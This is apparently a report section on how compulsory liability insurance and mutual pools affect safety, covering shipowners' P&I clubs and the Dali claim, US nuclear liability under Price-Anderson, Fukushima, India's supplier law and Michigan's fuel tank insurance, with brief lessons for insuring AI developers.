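Shipowners' protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs provide most of the insurance behind both the tanker conventions and the American certificates. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to The Royal Gazette. If compulsory insurance makes ships safer, it probably does so through the clubs, which decide which ships to cover and on what terms.

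### Members who insure one another

In the early 1700s the large marine insurance companies covered only the safest risks and charged high fees. Shipowners outside London formed clubs whose members shared the risk to all their ships, as Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover* describes. Clubs that insured shipowners' liability to other people followed in the mid-nineteenth century. They now cover liability for injuries, lost cargo, pollution, wreck removal and damage to property.

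A club has no outside shareholders. The UK P&I Club, for example, insures 6,952 ships, according to its *Directors' Report & Financial Statements* (2026). Its members elect a committee of shipowners, which elects the board, and a management company does the daily work.

Each member pays a premium, known as a call, for the ships it enters. The rate depends partly on a ship's size and type and the owner's claims record. The club aims to collect just enough to cover claims and expenses. After a bad year, it can levy a supplementary call on everyone it insured that year, including members who had no accidents.

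Most of what a member pays therefore goes toward other members' accidents. If a shipowner that contributes 1% of a club's calls causes an $8 million loss, its share is $80,000, so skimping on maintenance may save it money unless the club raises its rate or deductible. Müntzing's 2009 master's thesis, *Mutuality in P&I Insurance*, calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each member can overuse a shared fund at the others' expense. Some writers have proposed a similar mutual for AI developers; with five equal members, each would bear 20% of a loss.

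Investment income can keep members from seeing the cost of accidents at all. In 2025–26, the Group's clubs paid out about $250 million more in claims and expenses than they earned in premiums, but made about $1.1 billion on their investments, according to Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026). Their reserves rose to a record $6.8 billion.

### The Dali claim, layer by layer

No club could survive the largest claims alone. The most expensive accident in the clubs' history happened on March 26, 2024, when the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the clubs had set aside more than $2.8 billion for the claim by September 2026. The UK club's reserves of $586 million are about a fifth of the expected cost.

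The table divides $2.8 billion among the layers in force at the time, as described in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance contract (GXL) structure for 2024/25* (2023). The current limits come from the UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025).

| Who pays | Current layer (2026/27) | Dali claim |
|---|---|---|
| The shipowner's own club | First $10 million | $10 million |
| All the Group's clubs, through a pool | Next $90 million | $90 million |
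| Reinsurance | Next $2.25 billion | $2 billion |
| Overspill reinsurance | Next $1 billion | $700 million |

Each club pays a set share of the pool, which is smaller if the club has a good claims record. West P&I's share is 7.63%, which its *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) describes as comparatively low because of the club's recent claims. At that rate, a club would owe about $6.9 million of the Dali's $90 million. The clubs also own Hydra, a captive insurer in Bermuda that reinsures the upper part of the pool and kept up to $107.1 million of the first reinsurance layer that year. Altogether the clubs bore at most $207.1 million, or 7.4% of the claim.

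Outside reinsurers therefore had far more money at stake than the mutual, but the Group passes on the cost of reinsurance at a flat rate for each type of ship. For 2026/27 the rate is about $0.58 a ton for tankers carrying persistent oil, so the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker pays $57,580 however well it maintains the ship. Container ships pay about $1.02 a ton, 15% more than the year before, because of recent losses including the Dali, and the owners of well-run ships pay the increase too.

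If a claim exceeds all the reinsurance, the clubs can pay from their reserves or levy an overspill call on every member. Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* explains that each ship's contribution cannot exceed 2.5% of its liability limit for property damage under a 1976 convention. A 100,000-ton ship would therefore owe at most about SDR 315,000, or some $440,000 at the 2021 exchange rate. The Dali claim was the first to reach the overspill reinsurance, and about $300 million of that layer was still available in September. One reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million. The clubs advanced the money until it agreed, so the dispute did not lead to a call on shipowners.

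Cover for oil pollution is capped lower, at $1 billion, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *2025/26 Pool and GXL Reinsurance contract structure*. That is about eight times the most a tanker owner can owe under the Civil Liability Convention, but the litigation over the *Prestige* showed that victims cannot count on recovering the difference.

The Dali's victims fared very differently depending on what the law allowed them to claim. The ship's owner and manager tried to use an 1851 American statute to cap their liability at $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship, but they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion in May 2026, a little over two years after the accident. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the state considered the available insurance when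 deciding what to accept. It still intends to sue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, which no channeling rule protects.

Businesses that lost income did much worse. In September a federal judge dismissed most of the economic claims (Simpson 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). More than $3 billion of insurance did not help claimants whose losses the owner was not legally required to pay. The tanker conventions, by contrast, cover lost income.

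### How clubs try to keep out dangerous ships

A club first protects itself by choosing which ships to admit. Clubs generally insist that a ship hold a certificate from an approved classification society, and they inspect some ships themselves. Steamship Mutual's *Claims Risk Management* describes condition surveys for ships above certain ages when they apply to join. The stated reason is that one bad ship should not put undue risk on the whole membership. If a survey finds defects, the club can make repairs a condition of cover.

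Prices and deductibles give owners a reason to take care after they join. An owner with frequent claims can expect a higher rate, a larger deductible or both. In its *Renewal Summary 2026/27* (2025), Britannia P&I Club set a target of at least 5% more premium across its membership, plus higher deductibles. The deductible does more for safety than a general premium increase, because an owner pays it only after an accident, while the increase also falls on members with clean records.

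Clubs also give safety advice. The UK club offers free ship assessments, training materials and videos about past accidents, which its former ships' officers and engineers help produce. This advice is useful when an owner does not know about a danger, but less so when the owner knows and would rather not pay to remove it.

In 2026 the Group's clubs began requiring members to preserve their right of recourse against customers who ship dangerous goods without declaring them. The UK P&I Club suspects that such cargo was involved in several container-ship fires, one of which cost more than $100 million. A shipowner can't open every container, so recourse puts pressure on the customer, who knows what is inside. By acting together, the clubs prevent shipowners from competing for business by waiving this right.

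Where insurance is compulsory, a club's strongest sanction is to expel an owner or decline to renew the owner's cover. But the club then loses the owner's premiums, and another insurer may be willing to provide cover instead.

Owners may accept these rules more readily from an insurer they help run. Müntzing argues that mutual ownership gives loss-prevention schemes legitimacy, although he finds no particular advantage from it in identifying bad risks before they join. Bennett (2000), in *Mutuality at a Distance*, similarly concludes that the clubs' rules and surveillance depend on trust as well as formal organization. Trust is harder to maintain among the owners of thousands of ships around the world than among owners in one eighteenth-century port.

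### Do insured ships behave better?

The research suggests that the clubs improve ship safety slightly at most. *Mutual risk* (Bennett, 2001) examined how the clubs' shared interest in avoiding losses affected individual owners, and concluded that clubs make a "modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation. This is a scholar's judgment, not an estimate of how many accidents the clubs prevented.

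Port inspectors record a ship's deficiencies, such as faulty equipment or missing documents, and can detain a ship until its owner corrects serious ones. In a 2022 report on dry bulk carriers, ships in Group clubs averaged 1.46 deficiencies per inspection, compared with 2.34 for the industry, according to International Bulk Journal's *Report highlights INTERCARGO members’ commitment to quality* (2022).

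That gap is too large to take at face value. If Group ships accounted for 90% of inspections, the other ships would have to average more than ten deficiencies each for the industry average to reach 2.34. Either Group ships make up a much smaller share of inspections than of tonnage, or the industry figure excludes them. Either way, the comparison is probably between larger, newer ships and smaller, older ones.

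There is a similar gap for members of INTERCARGO, a trade association for owners of dry bulk carriers that provides no insurance. Inspectors detained 1.5% of its members' ships in 2025, against 2.5% worldwide, according to Dry Cargo International's *INTERCARGO member fleets continue to outperform on safety and compliance*. Careful owners may be more likely to join associations and good clubs. The clubs also select for quality, so their ships could have better records even if membership changed nobody's conduct.

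Records also vary within the Group. In the 2022 report, the best club's bulk carriers averaged 1.21 deficiencies and the worst club's averaged 2.17, although all the clubs share large claims and buy reinsurance together. The best club may supervise its members more strictly, or it may have attracted better ones. The UK P&I Club once advertised its low figure in *UK Club comes top of Intercargo study on Port State Control benchmarking*, so clubs evidently see some commercial value in a good fleet.

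All these figures are descriptive. A causal study could follow ships as they move between insurers, or compare ships just under and just over the age at which a club requires a survey. If deficiencies fell sharply at that age, the survey would be a plausible cause. Accident totals are even less informative about the effect of insurance. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) reports 16% fewer shipping incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but the clubs insured most of the world's tonnage in both years.

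Outsiders also have trouble checking the clubs' results. Lockton, a broker, complains in *Market Trends* that the Group has become less willing to tell brokers and members the number and size of pool claims. Requiring an AI insurer to publish anonymized claims would be a cheap way to avoid this problem.

Some insurers tolerate conduct that a regulator would want to stop. In *Curbing “Dark” Activity at Sea*, Bunwaree describes how insurers in England cover fishing vessels that switch off their mandatory tracking systems. Those vessels could not operate without insurance, so Bunwaree calls the insurers enablers. An insurer has a financial reason to object only if the breach is likely to lead to claims.

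### Competition between insurers

Clubs compete for ships, so a strict club can lose business. An owner who faces a survey or a higher deductible can ask for a quote elsewhere. Gallagher reports that competition for new tonnage is at an all-time high, even as the clubs are under pressure to match their premiums more closely to risk.

The International Group Agreement restrains this shopping around by limiting how far one club may undercut another to win its ships. Müntzing describes it as essentially a pricing agreement. It helps safety somewhat, because an owner with a bad record cannot so easily escape a surcharge by switching clubs. The agreement also protects clubs from price competition that would benefit careful owners.

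The European Commission has examined the agreement several times under competition law and has let it continue, after requiring what Müntzing calls minor changes to pricing practices. It opened another investigation in 2010 and closed it in 2012 without finding an infringement. A legislature that wanted AI insurers to share claims and safety standards would also have to decide whether competition law should allow it, because firms that agree on how to price risk can also agree to overcharge.

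Owners can leave the Group and buy liability cover from other insurers for a fixed premium, with no supplementary calls. These insurers often cover smaller ships and set lower limits. Group clubs also sell some fixed-premium policies. A fixed-premium insurer can inspect ships and charge more for bad records, just as a mutual can, but its customers have no stake in one another's accidents. Because owners can buy this cover, leaving a club need not put them out of business, provided that governments accept the other insurer's certificate.

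### Iranian oil and the power of a certificate

Compulsory insurance lets a government stop ships it does not own, register or inspect. The tanker conventions require insurance for oil cargoes, and a 2009 European Union directive extends a similar rule to most ships of 300 tons or more. If a ship arrives without proof of insurance, the port can order it to leave, and other EU ports must then turn it away until the owner produces the certificate.

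From July 1, 2012, the EU prohibited European companies from insuring tankers that carried Iranian crude, to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear program. Most Group clubs operated from Europe, and the others relied on them to share large claims through the pool and on European reinsurers to cover claims above the pool's limit. Tankers that had full cover for carrying Iranian oil in June could no longer get that cover in July, although nothing about the ships had changed.

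The effect then depended on whether the buyers' governments would accept weaker cover or guarantee the tankers themselves. Japan's parliament approved a state guarantee of up to $7.6 billion per tanker, which allowed imports to continue. South Korea suspended imports, then resumed them after Iran offered to deliver the oil in Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance. India also admitted tankers with Iranian cover.

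Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The insurance ban contributed, but Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States had tightened its financial sanctions, so the ban's separate effect is unknown. The ban's main lesson for AI is that an insurance mandate would need someone to enforce it as ports do for ships, such as a cloud provider that must refuse to run an uninsured model.

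### Tankers outside the system

Tankers have since kept carrying Russian oil in defiance of sanctions because enough ports stay open to them. The G7 countries let their insurers cover Russian crude only if it sells below a price cap. During 2025 the EU adopted four more packages of sanctions that increasingly targeted these tankers, known as the "shadow fleet". By October it had listed 557 vessels, which may not enter EU ports or buy European insurance. The total was close to 600 in December, and in February 2026 the European Commission proposed raising it to 640.

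These lists include only ships that the EU has identified, so they do not show the size of the whole fleet or the number of uninsured ships. Some of the tankers have policies from Russian insurers, several of which India has approved for ships entering its ports. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on two of the largest, Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie, which makes it doubtful that a foreign victim could collect from them, even if the policies are genuine.

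Other certificates are false. In 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that ships in the shadow fleet had sailed with papers from Ro Marine, a company that Norway's financial regulator had never licensed to sell insurance. A certificate protects victims only if someone confirms that the insurer exists, is licensed and can pay.

A ship excluded from the clubs can become more dangerous if it keeps sailing. Its owner no longer faces the club's surveys or threat of expulsion, and victims lose access to the Group's pool and reinsurance. Foreign policy may still justify sanctions, but some of the added risk falls on coastal states that had no part in the trade.

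Those states have limited powers over ships that pass without entering port. In July 2025 Sweden and Germany began asking more passing tankers for insurance details. The answers help identify suspicious ships, but international law generally protects a ship's right of passage, so a state cannot turn a ship back just because it lacks insurance. A spill from an uninsured ship could leave the 1992 Fund with the whole bill, as the Gulfstream spill did.

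## Nuclear power: one liable operator, pooled insurance and inspection by peers

A government can enforce an insurance requirement on a nuclear plant more easily than on a tanker, because the plant can't move. The United States has 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and each needs liability cover to keep its license. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires this cover and limits what the industry can owe after an accident.

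### Why suppliers and insurers held back

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, but few wanted to take the risk. In 1957 the government study WASH-740 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. A company that sold one component could lose its whole business in the resulting lawsuits. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out unless it limited their liability.

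Insurers were also cautious, because they normally set prices from past claims and spread losses over thousands of customers, but here they had a handful of reactors and no accidents to learn from. In 1956 they formed a pool in which each company took a fixed share of every policy and did not have to cover the share of any member that failed to pay. The pool offered $60 million of cover, though no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

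That was still less than 1% of the worst case in WASH-740. Congress added as much as $500 million in federal money and capped total liability at $560 million, about 8% of the worst case. The original Act thus removed almost all of the industry's risk, but victims would still have borne most of the losses from a worst-case accident.

### The American and international versions

Most other nuclear countries use legal channeling rather than Price-Anderson's economic form. Both the Paris Convention of 1960 and the International Atomic Energy Agency's Vienna Convention of 1963 require it. The table uses the amounts in the conventions' latest versions, which not every member has adopted.

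| | Price-Anderson Act | Paris Convention | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a court can hold liable | Anyone legally responsible | The operator only | The operator only |
| Must victims prove fault? | Sometimes | No | No |
| Money for one accident | About $16.3 billion | At least €700 million from the operator; €1.5 billion with public funds | At least SDR 300 million, part of which may be public money |
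| Source of the upper layer | Owners of all large reactors | Governments | Governments |

American victims do not automatically benefit from strict liability. Since 1966, operators have had to give up most of their defenses if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radiation. Claimants then have to prove only that the radiation caused their loss and how much they lost. The NRC decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify. Without that declaration, claimants may have to prove fault, and many courts hold that federal safety standards override stricter state ones. Klesmith (2026), in *Rethinking Nuclear Liability in the Age of Small Modular Reactors*, argues that this override no longer serves the industry or the public.

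Economic channeling also gives outsiders less certainty. In July 2026, Japanese lenders were hesitating over a $40 billion project to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for an American meltdown. US officials had told them they would bear none but had not put this in writing, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reproduces a Financial Times report. The Act's cover extends to anyone who is liable, so a lender that lost a lawsuit would probably not have to pay, but legal channeling would prevent victims from suing the lender.

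### Who would pay for an American accident

Each American nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance, the most that private insurers offer. The owners of all large reactors share the cost of damage above that amount, equally per reactor. They pay through retrospective premiums, which are owed only after an accident and can reach about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money would otherwise run out. Ninety-five reactors take part, including a closed one in California. The full amount, including the surcharge, is therefore $500 million plus 95 times $165.9 million, or about $16.3 billion.

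| Damage | Plant's insurers | Each reactor in the scheme | All reactors together | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $15.8 billion | $73.7 billion |

If losses exceed the limit, Congress has promised to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate". The Act does not say where the money would come from. Congress could use tax revenue, charge the industry or decide to pay less than the full loss.

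The owners would also need almost seven years to pay the whole second layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that retrospective premiums cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion across all reactors. A federal court must approve a plan for ranking claims before payments exceed 15% of the available funds, so victims of a very large accident could face the same kind of delay as those of the Hebei Spirit oil spill.

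Congress created the second layer in 1975 to replace federal money. The charge was then $5 million per reactor. The two private layers together reached the old limit of $560 million in 1982, when the 80th large reactor was licensed. Later amendments raised the charge and linked it to inflation. Almost all the real growth in cover has come from this layer. The insurers' original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $500 million they offer today.

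The second layer weakens each plant owner's incentive to take care. In the $10 billion accident, the owner at fault pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else, which is about 1% of the damage if it has one reactor. But the owners of the other 94 reactors pay for an accident they did not cause, so they have a financial reason to check on other plants.

### Who watches the plants

Three bodies besides the NRC inspect American plants. The original insurance pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), covers harm to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the plants' owners control, covers damage at the site. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sells no insurance. Power companies founded it in 1979, months after Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants.

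ANI's engineers look for anything that could lead to a claim or make one harder to defend. ANI's Seth Breitmaier says in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, that they check groundwater monitoring, fire protection, waste handling and emergency response, among other things. They also examine how the plant measures and limits its workers' exposure to radiation. An early account, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, explains that workers' claims had become a more realistic source of losses than a major accident.

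To judge whether a new plant is ready to run, American Nuclear Insurers follows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review and reads the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' work where available. This saves money, but the insurer then relies partly on the bodies whose mistakes it might otherwise catch.

The engineers' findings affect the price of the policy through a rating factor, as does the number of people living nearby. Premiums are small, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. About 75% of each premium goes into a reserve, and after ten years the pool returns part of it. The refund depends on losses across the whole industry, so an accident at one plant reduces the refunds to the others, however careful they are.

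NEIL has more at stake in the condition of the reactor. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged plant, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. NEIL is the only company that provides this cover, and it employs its own loss-prevention engineers. After heavy losses it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, though it has never done so, according to AM Best, a credit rating agency. In 2019 ANI also passed 27.1% of the exposure under each liability policy to NEIL, so the plants' owners indirectly bear part of the first layer as well.

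INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. A poor grade therefore embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose companies would help pay for an accident. Keeping the grades confidential makes plants more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgment.

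INPO can also impose a severe sanction by expelling a company. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, and only NEIL sells the site insurance that the NRC requires. An expelled company could therefore lose its insurance and then its right to run the plant. Expulsion is too drastic for ordinary lapses, but the insurance requirement makes INPO membership very hard to refuse.

### The executives who lost their jobs

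Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the industry's belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which proposes a similar liability and insurance system for frontier AI, reports that Rees found INPO very effective. Rees's best-known example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. After its owner, Philadelphia Electric, ignored repeated warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sending its criticisms to the company's board and the NRC. The chief operating officer and the chief executive both lost their jobs.

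The NRC had closed Peach Bottom in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. When INPO wrote to the board the following January, the company had been paying for an idle plant for more than nine months. INPO told the directors whom to blame, but the shutdown had given them an urgent reason to listen. The case is strong evidence that peers can get careless managers removed when a regulator has already stopped the plant, and weaker evidence that they could do it without that shutdown.

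John Gudgel reached similarly favorable conclusions about the insurers in a 2022 dissertation, which Trout also summarizes. Gudgel found that ANI's specialist engineers inspected plants regularly and gave owners their reports and recommendations. Because ANI has no competitor in liability insurance, customers can't take its advice and then buy a cheaper policy elsewhere. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel 2023) examines how insurance affected safety over the history of the Act and its renewals. Such a history can show how insurers influence a plant, but not how many accidents they prevent.

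### Insurance, regulation and the fear of closure

The cost of a shutdown is a much stronger incentive than the liability premium. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $45 per megawatt-hour earns about $1.08 million a day, which is about what a year of liability insurance costs. Even if a bad inspection doubled the premium, the owner would lose less than it would from a two-day closure, and Peach Bottom stayed closed for two years.

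An accident also destroys the owner's property. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and litigation, so owners would have had good reason to prevent a meltdown even if they owed the public nothing. An AI developer might lose much less of its own property if one of its models harmed strangers. The same liability rules would therefore probably achieve less elsewhere than the nuclear record suggests.

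American reactors became more reliable after 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% or more since the early 2000s. Fewer breakdowns are good for both safety and profits. But no one has isolated the effect of insurance from the other changes in those decades: the NRC tightened its rules, INPO spread better practices, and companies with many reactors bought plants from companies with few.

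Insurance probably helped most by reducing the risks that ANI inspects closely, such as workers' exposure to radiation and leaks into groundwater, and by making INPO membership unavoidable. Its effect on the probability of a meltdown is more doubtful. INPO grew out of a fear that another accident would turn the public and the government against every plant. Trout likewise attributes the industry's successful self-regulation partly to fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action.

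All these inspectors can miss the same danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and neither the insurers nor INPO had stopped the plant. Several layers of oversight protect less than they appear to if each inspector trusts the others' findings.

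### How quickly Three Mile Island's victims were paid

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and people sent back several thousand dollars. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

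Health claims took much longer. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation, but the courts found too little evidence that the accident had caused them. The last litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Including legal costs, the insurers spent about $71 million, or about half of the $140 million then available. They could pay the early claims quickly because those claims were small, easy to check and well within the limit.

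Insurers stayed in the market after the accident. The pool raised its limit to $160 million the same year, and prices rose only modestly. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute this to the Act's requirement that plants buy all the cover available, because it guaranteed insurers a steady market. Much of that section of their report comes from ANI, which benefits from the requirement.

### Fukushima: unlimited liability and a state rescue

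Unlike America's law, Japan's set no upper limit on the operator's liability, which was strict and exclusive. But it required only ¥120 billion of cover per site, or about $1.1 billion. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated. Damage to the public has since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The required cover would have paid about 1% of that.

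TEPCO could not have paid the rest. The government created a public body to finance the company's compensation payments, and in 2012 it took a controlling stake in TEPCO. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies must repay the compensation money over several decades. Japan made the rest of the industry share the cost after the accident, whereas American law had fixed each reactor's share in advance.

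Evacuated households began to receive advance payments of ¥1 million, about $12,000 at the time, in April 2011. When the full claims process opened that September, TEPCO sent victims a form of about 60 pages with a 156-page guide, and had to simplify the paperwork after complaints. Under exclusive liability, victims knew where to claim, but a nearly insolvent company was in charge of assessing their losses. Several thousand people sued the reactors' makers, General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, and a Tokyo court rejected their claims in 2016.

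Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough either. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, well above the plant's defenses, but the company had not built a higher seawall by 2011. TEPCO could not have paid the full damages from a disaster of that size. Private nuclear policies in Japan also excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which the state covered under a separate agreement, so private insurers had no financial reason to ask about the seawall.

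The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit would be $47.8 billion if a similar accident struck three reactors at one American site, because the second layer would apply to each reactor separately. That is far more than Japan had arranged beforehand, but about half the reported damage. In both countries, full compensation for the worst accidents depends on the government's willingness to pay.

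### Is the limit a subsidy?

Critics call the American liability limit a subsidy because nuclear companies do not insure the largest losses they could cause. In a 1998 article, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes estimated its value at about $2.3 million per reactor per year. For today's 94 reactors, that would be about $218 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, too small to affect whether anyone builds a plant.

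The estimate corrected an earlier one of about $22 million per reactor, which was nearly ten times as high. Both sets of economists used the price of ordinary nuclear policies to infer the cost of insuring disasters that had never occurred, so modest changes in method produced very different answers. Horst's *The Economics of Nuclear Power* also revises earlier work, including the definition of the subsidy. The low figure suggests that the subsidy is small on average, but it doesn't show that the limit is harmless when the damage from an accident exceeds it.

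Supporters reply that victims would get less without the Act, because a single operator might go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion. This is a good argument for compulsory, shared cover, but it does not justify the limit. A legislature could require the same $16.3 billion and also let victims pursue the operator's remaining assets. Before it closed its last reactors in 2023, Germany combined unlimited liability with about €2.5 billion of guaranteed cover, most of it shared among the plants' owners.

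The subsidy is easier to see for reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not join the second layer. One planned design, a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, would need at most $74 million of insurance under 2025 rules. The federal government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, so taxpayers could bear 87% or more of the covered loss. This is almost the same arrangement as in 1957, with the same limit and no adjustment for inflation.

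### Suppliers and India's experiment

Shielding suppliers from liability removes one of their reasons to sell safe equipment. Defenders answer that the operator chooses its suppliers, tests what it buys and can stop buying from a bad one. The NRC can also penalize suppliers that conceal defects. These checks work better on parts that an operator can inspect and replace than on a reactor's basic design, which the supplier understands better than the operator and the operator must keep for decades.

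American law still requires suppliers to fund the country's contributions to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a treaty under which member countries help pay for one another's nuclear accidents. The treaty lets the United States keep economic channeling. In 2025 the government was still working out how to divide the cost among suppliers. A supplier would owe its share whether or not its equipment was involved, so the charge spreads the cost without punishing bad work. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) nevertheless calls compliance with the treaty vitally important for nuclear exports, because the treaty protects American companies that sell abroad.

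India tried leaving suppliers exposed to liability. Its parliament passed a nuclear liability law in 2010, soon after a court gave light sentences to managers convicted over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands. The law channeled victims' claims to the operator and capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, then about $330 million. But Section 17(b) let the operator recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service caused the accident. Another section left suppliers unsure whether victims could also sue them under ordinary law, with no cap.

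Foreign suppliers objected to both provisions. The government tried to reassure them with rules that limited the amount and duration of recourse, and in 2015 Indian insurers formed a pool to cover the risk. Even so, neither America's Westinghouse nor France's EDF had begun building any of its planned reactors in India when the law ended in 2025. Russia's state-owned Rosatom did build there, and India kept building reactors of its own design.

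The law was probably an important obstacle, but not the only one. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns in the United States, and the French project also faced local opposition and disputes over price. The maximum recourse claim was small compared with the cost of a reactor, so suppliers may have worried more about the possibility of uncapped lawsuits. The law produced no clear evidence about safety, because the foreign companies that might have improved their designs in response never sold a reactor under it.

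In December 2025, India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. The Act removed the operator's automatic recourse for defective equipment. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone intended to cause the damage, much as under the Paris Convention. A buyer with enough bargaining power can still insist on recourse, but only before it signs the contract.

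## Fuel tanks, oil wells and cyber cover: measured effects of insurance on safety

Nuclear insurers and shipowners' clubs work alongside strict regulators, so it is hard to tell how many accidents the insurance itself prevents. Gas stations and oil wells allow better tests because there are many thousands of them, some have accidents every year, and individual American states have changed their insurance rules while their neighbors did not. The studies below test the effects of compulsory cover and how insurers price it, but not the effects of exclusive liability.

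### Michigan closes its fuel tank fund

Most gas stations keep fuel in buried tanks, and old steel tanks corrode and leak into the groundwater. The average clean-up costs about $125,000, and a bad leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. In 1988 the federal government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. They could buy at least $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund that offered similar cover.

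Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to find private insurance.

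Private insurers charged according to risk. In 1997 three of them charged between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new three-tank fiberglass system. For a 1975 system with bare steel tanks, two charged $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused to insure it.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change. The table shows the average number of sites per 100 that reported a leak each year.

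| | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

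This estimate assumes that without the change, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If the rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to 3.51, then private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks over the eight years. That effect is still large, but more than a third smaller than the original estimate.

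About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. They cut the number of tanks in service by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois barely changed theirs. One large insurer's price list helps explain why: replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 that Yin and colleagues estimate as the added cost of replacing them early. The other half came from closures. Michigan's stations did not close at a higher rate than Illinois's, but those that closed had been leaking more.

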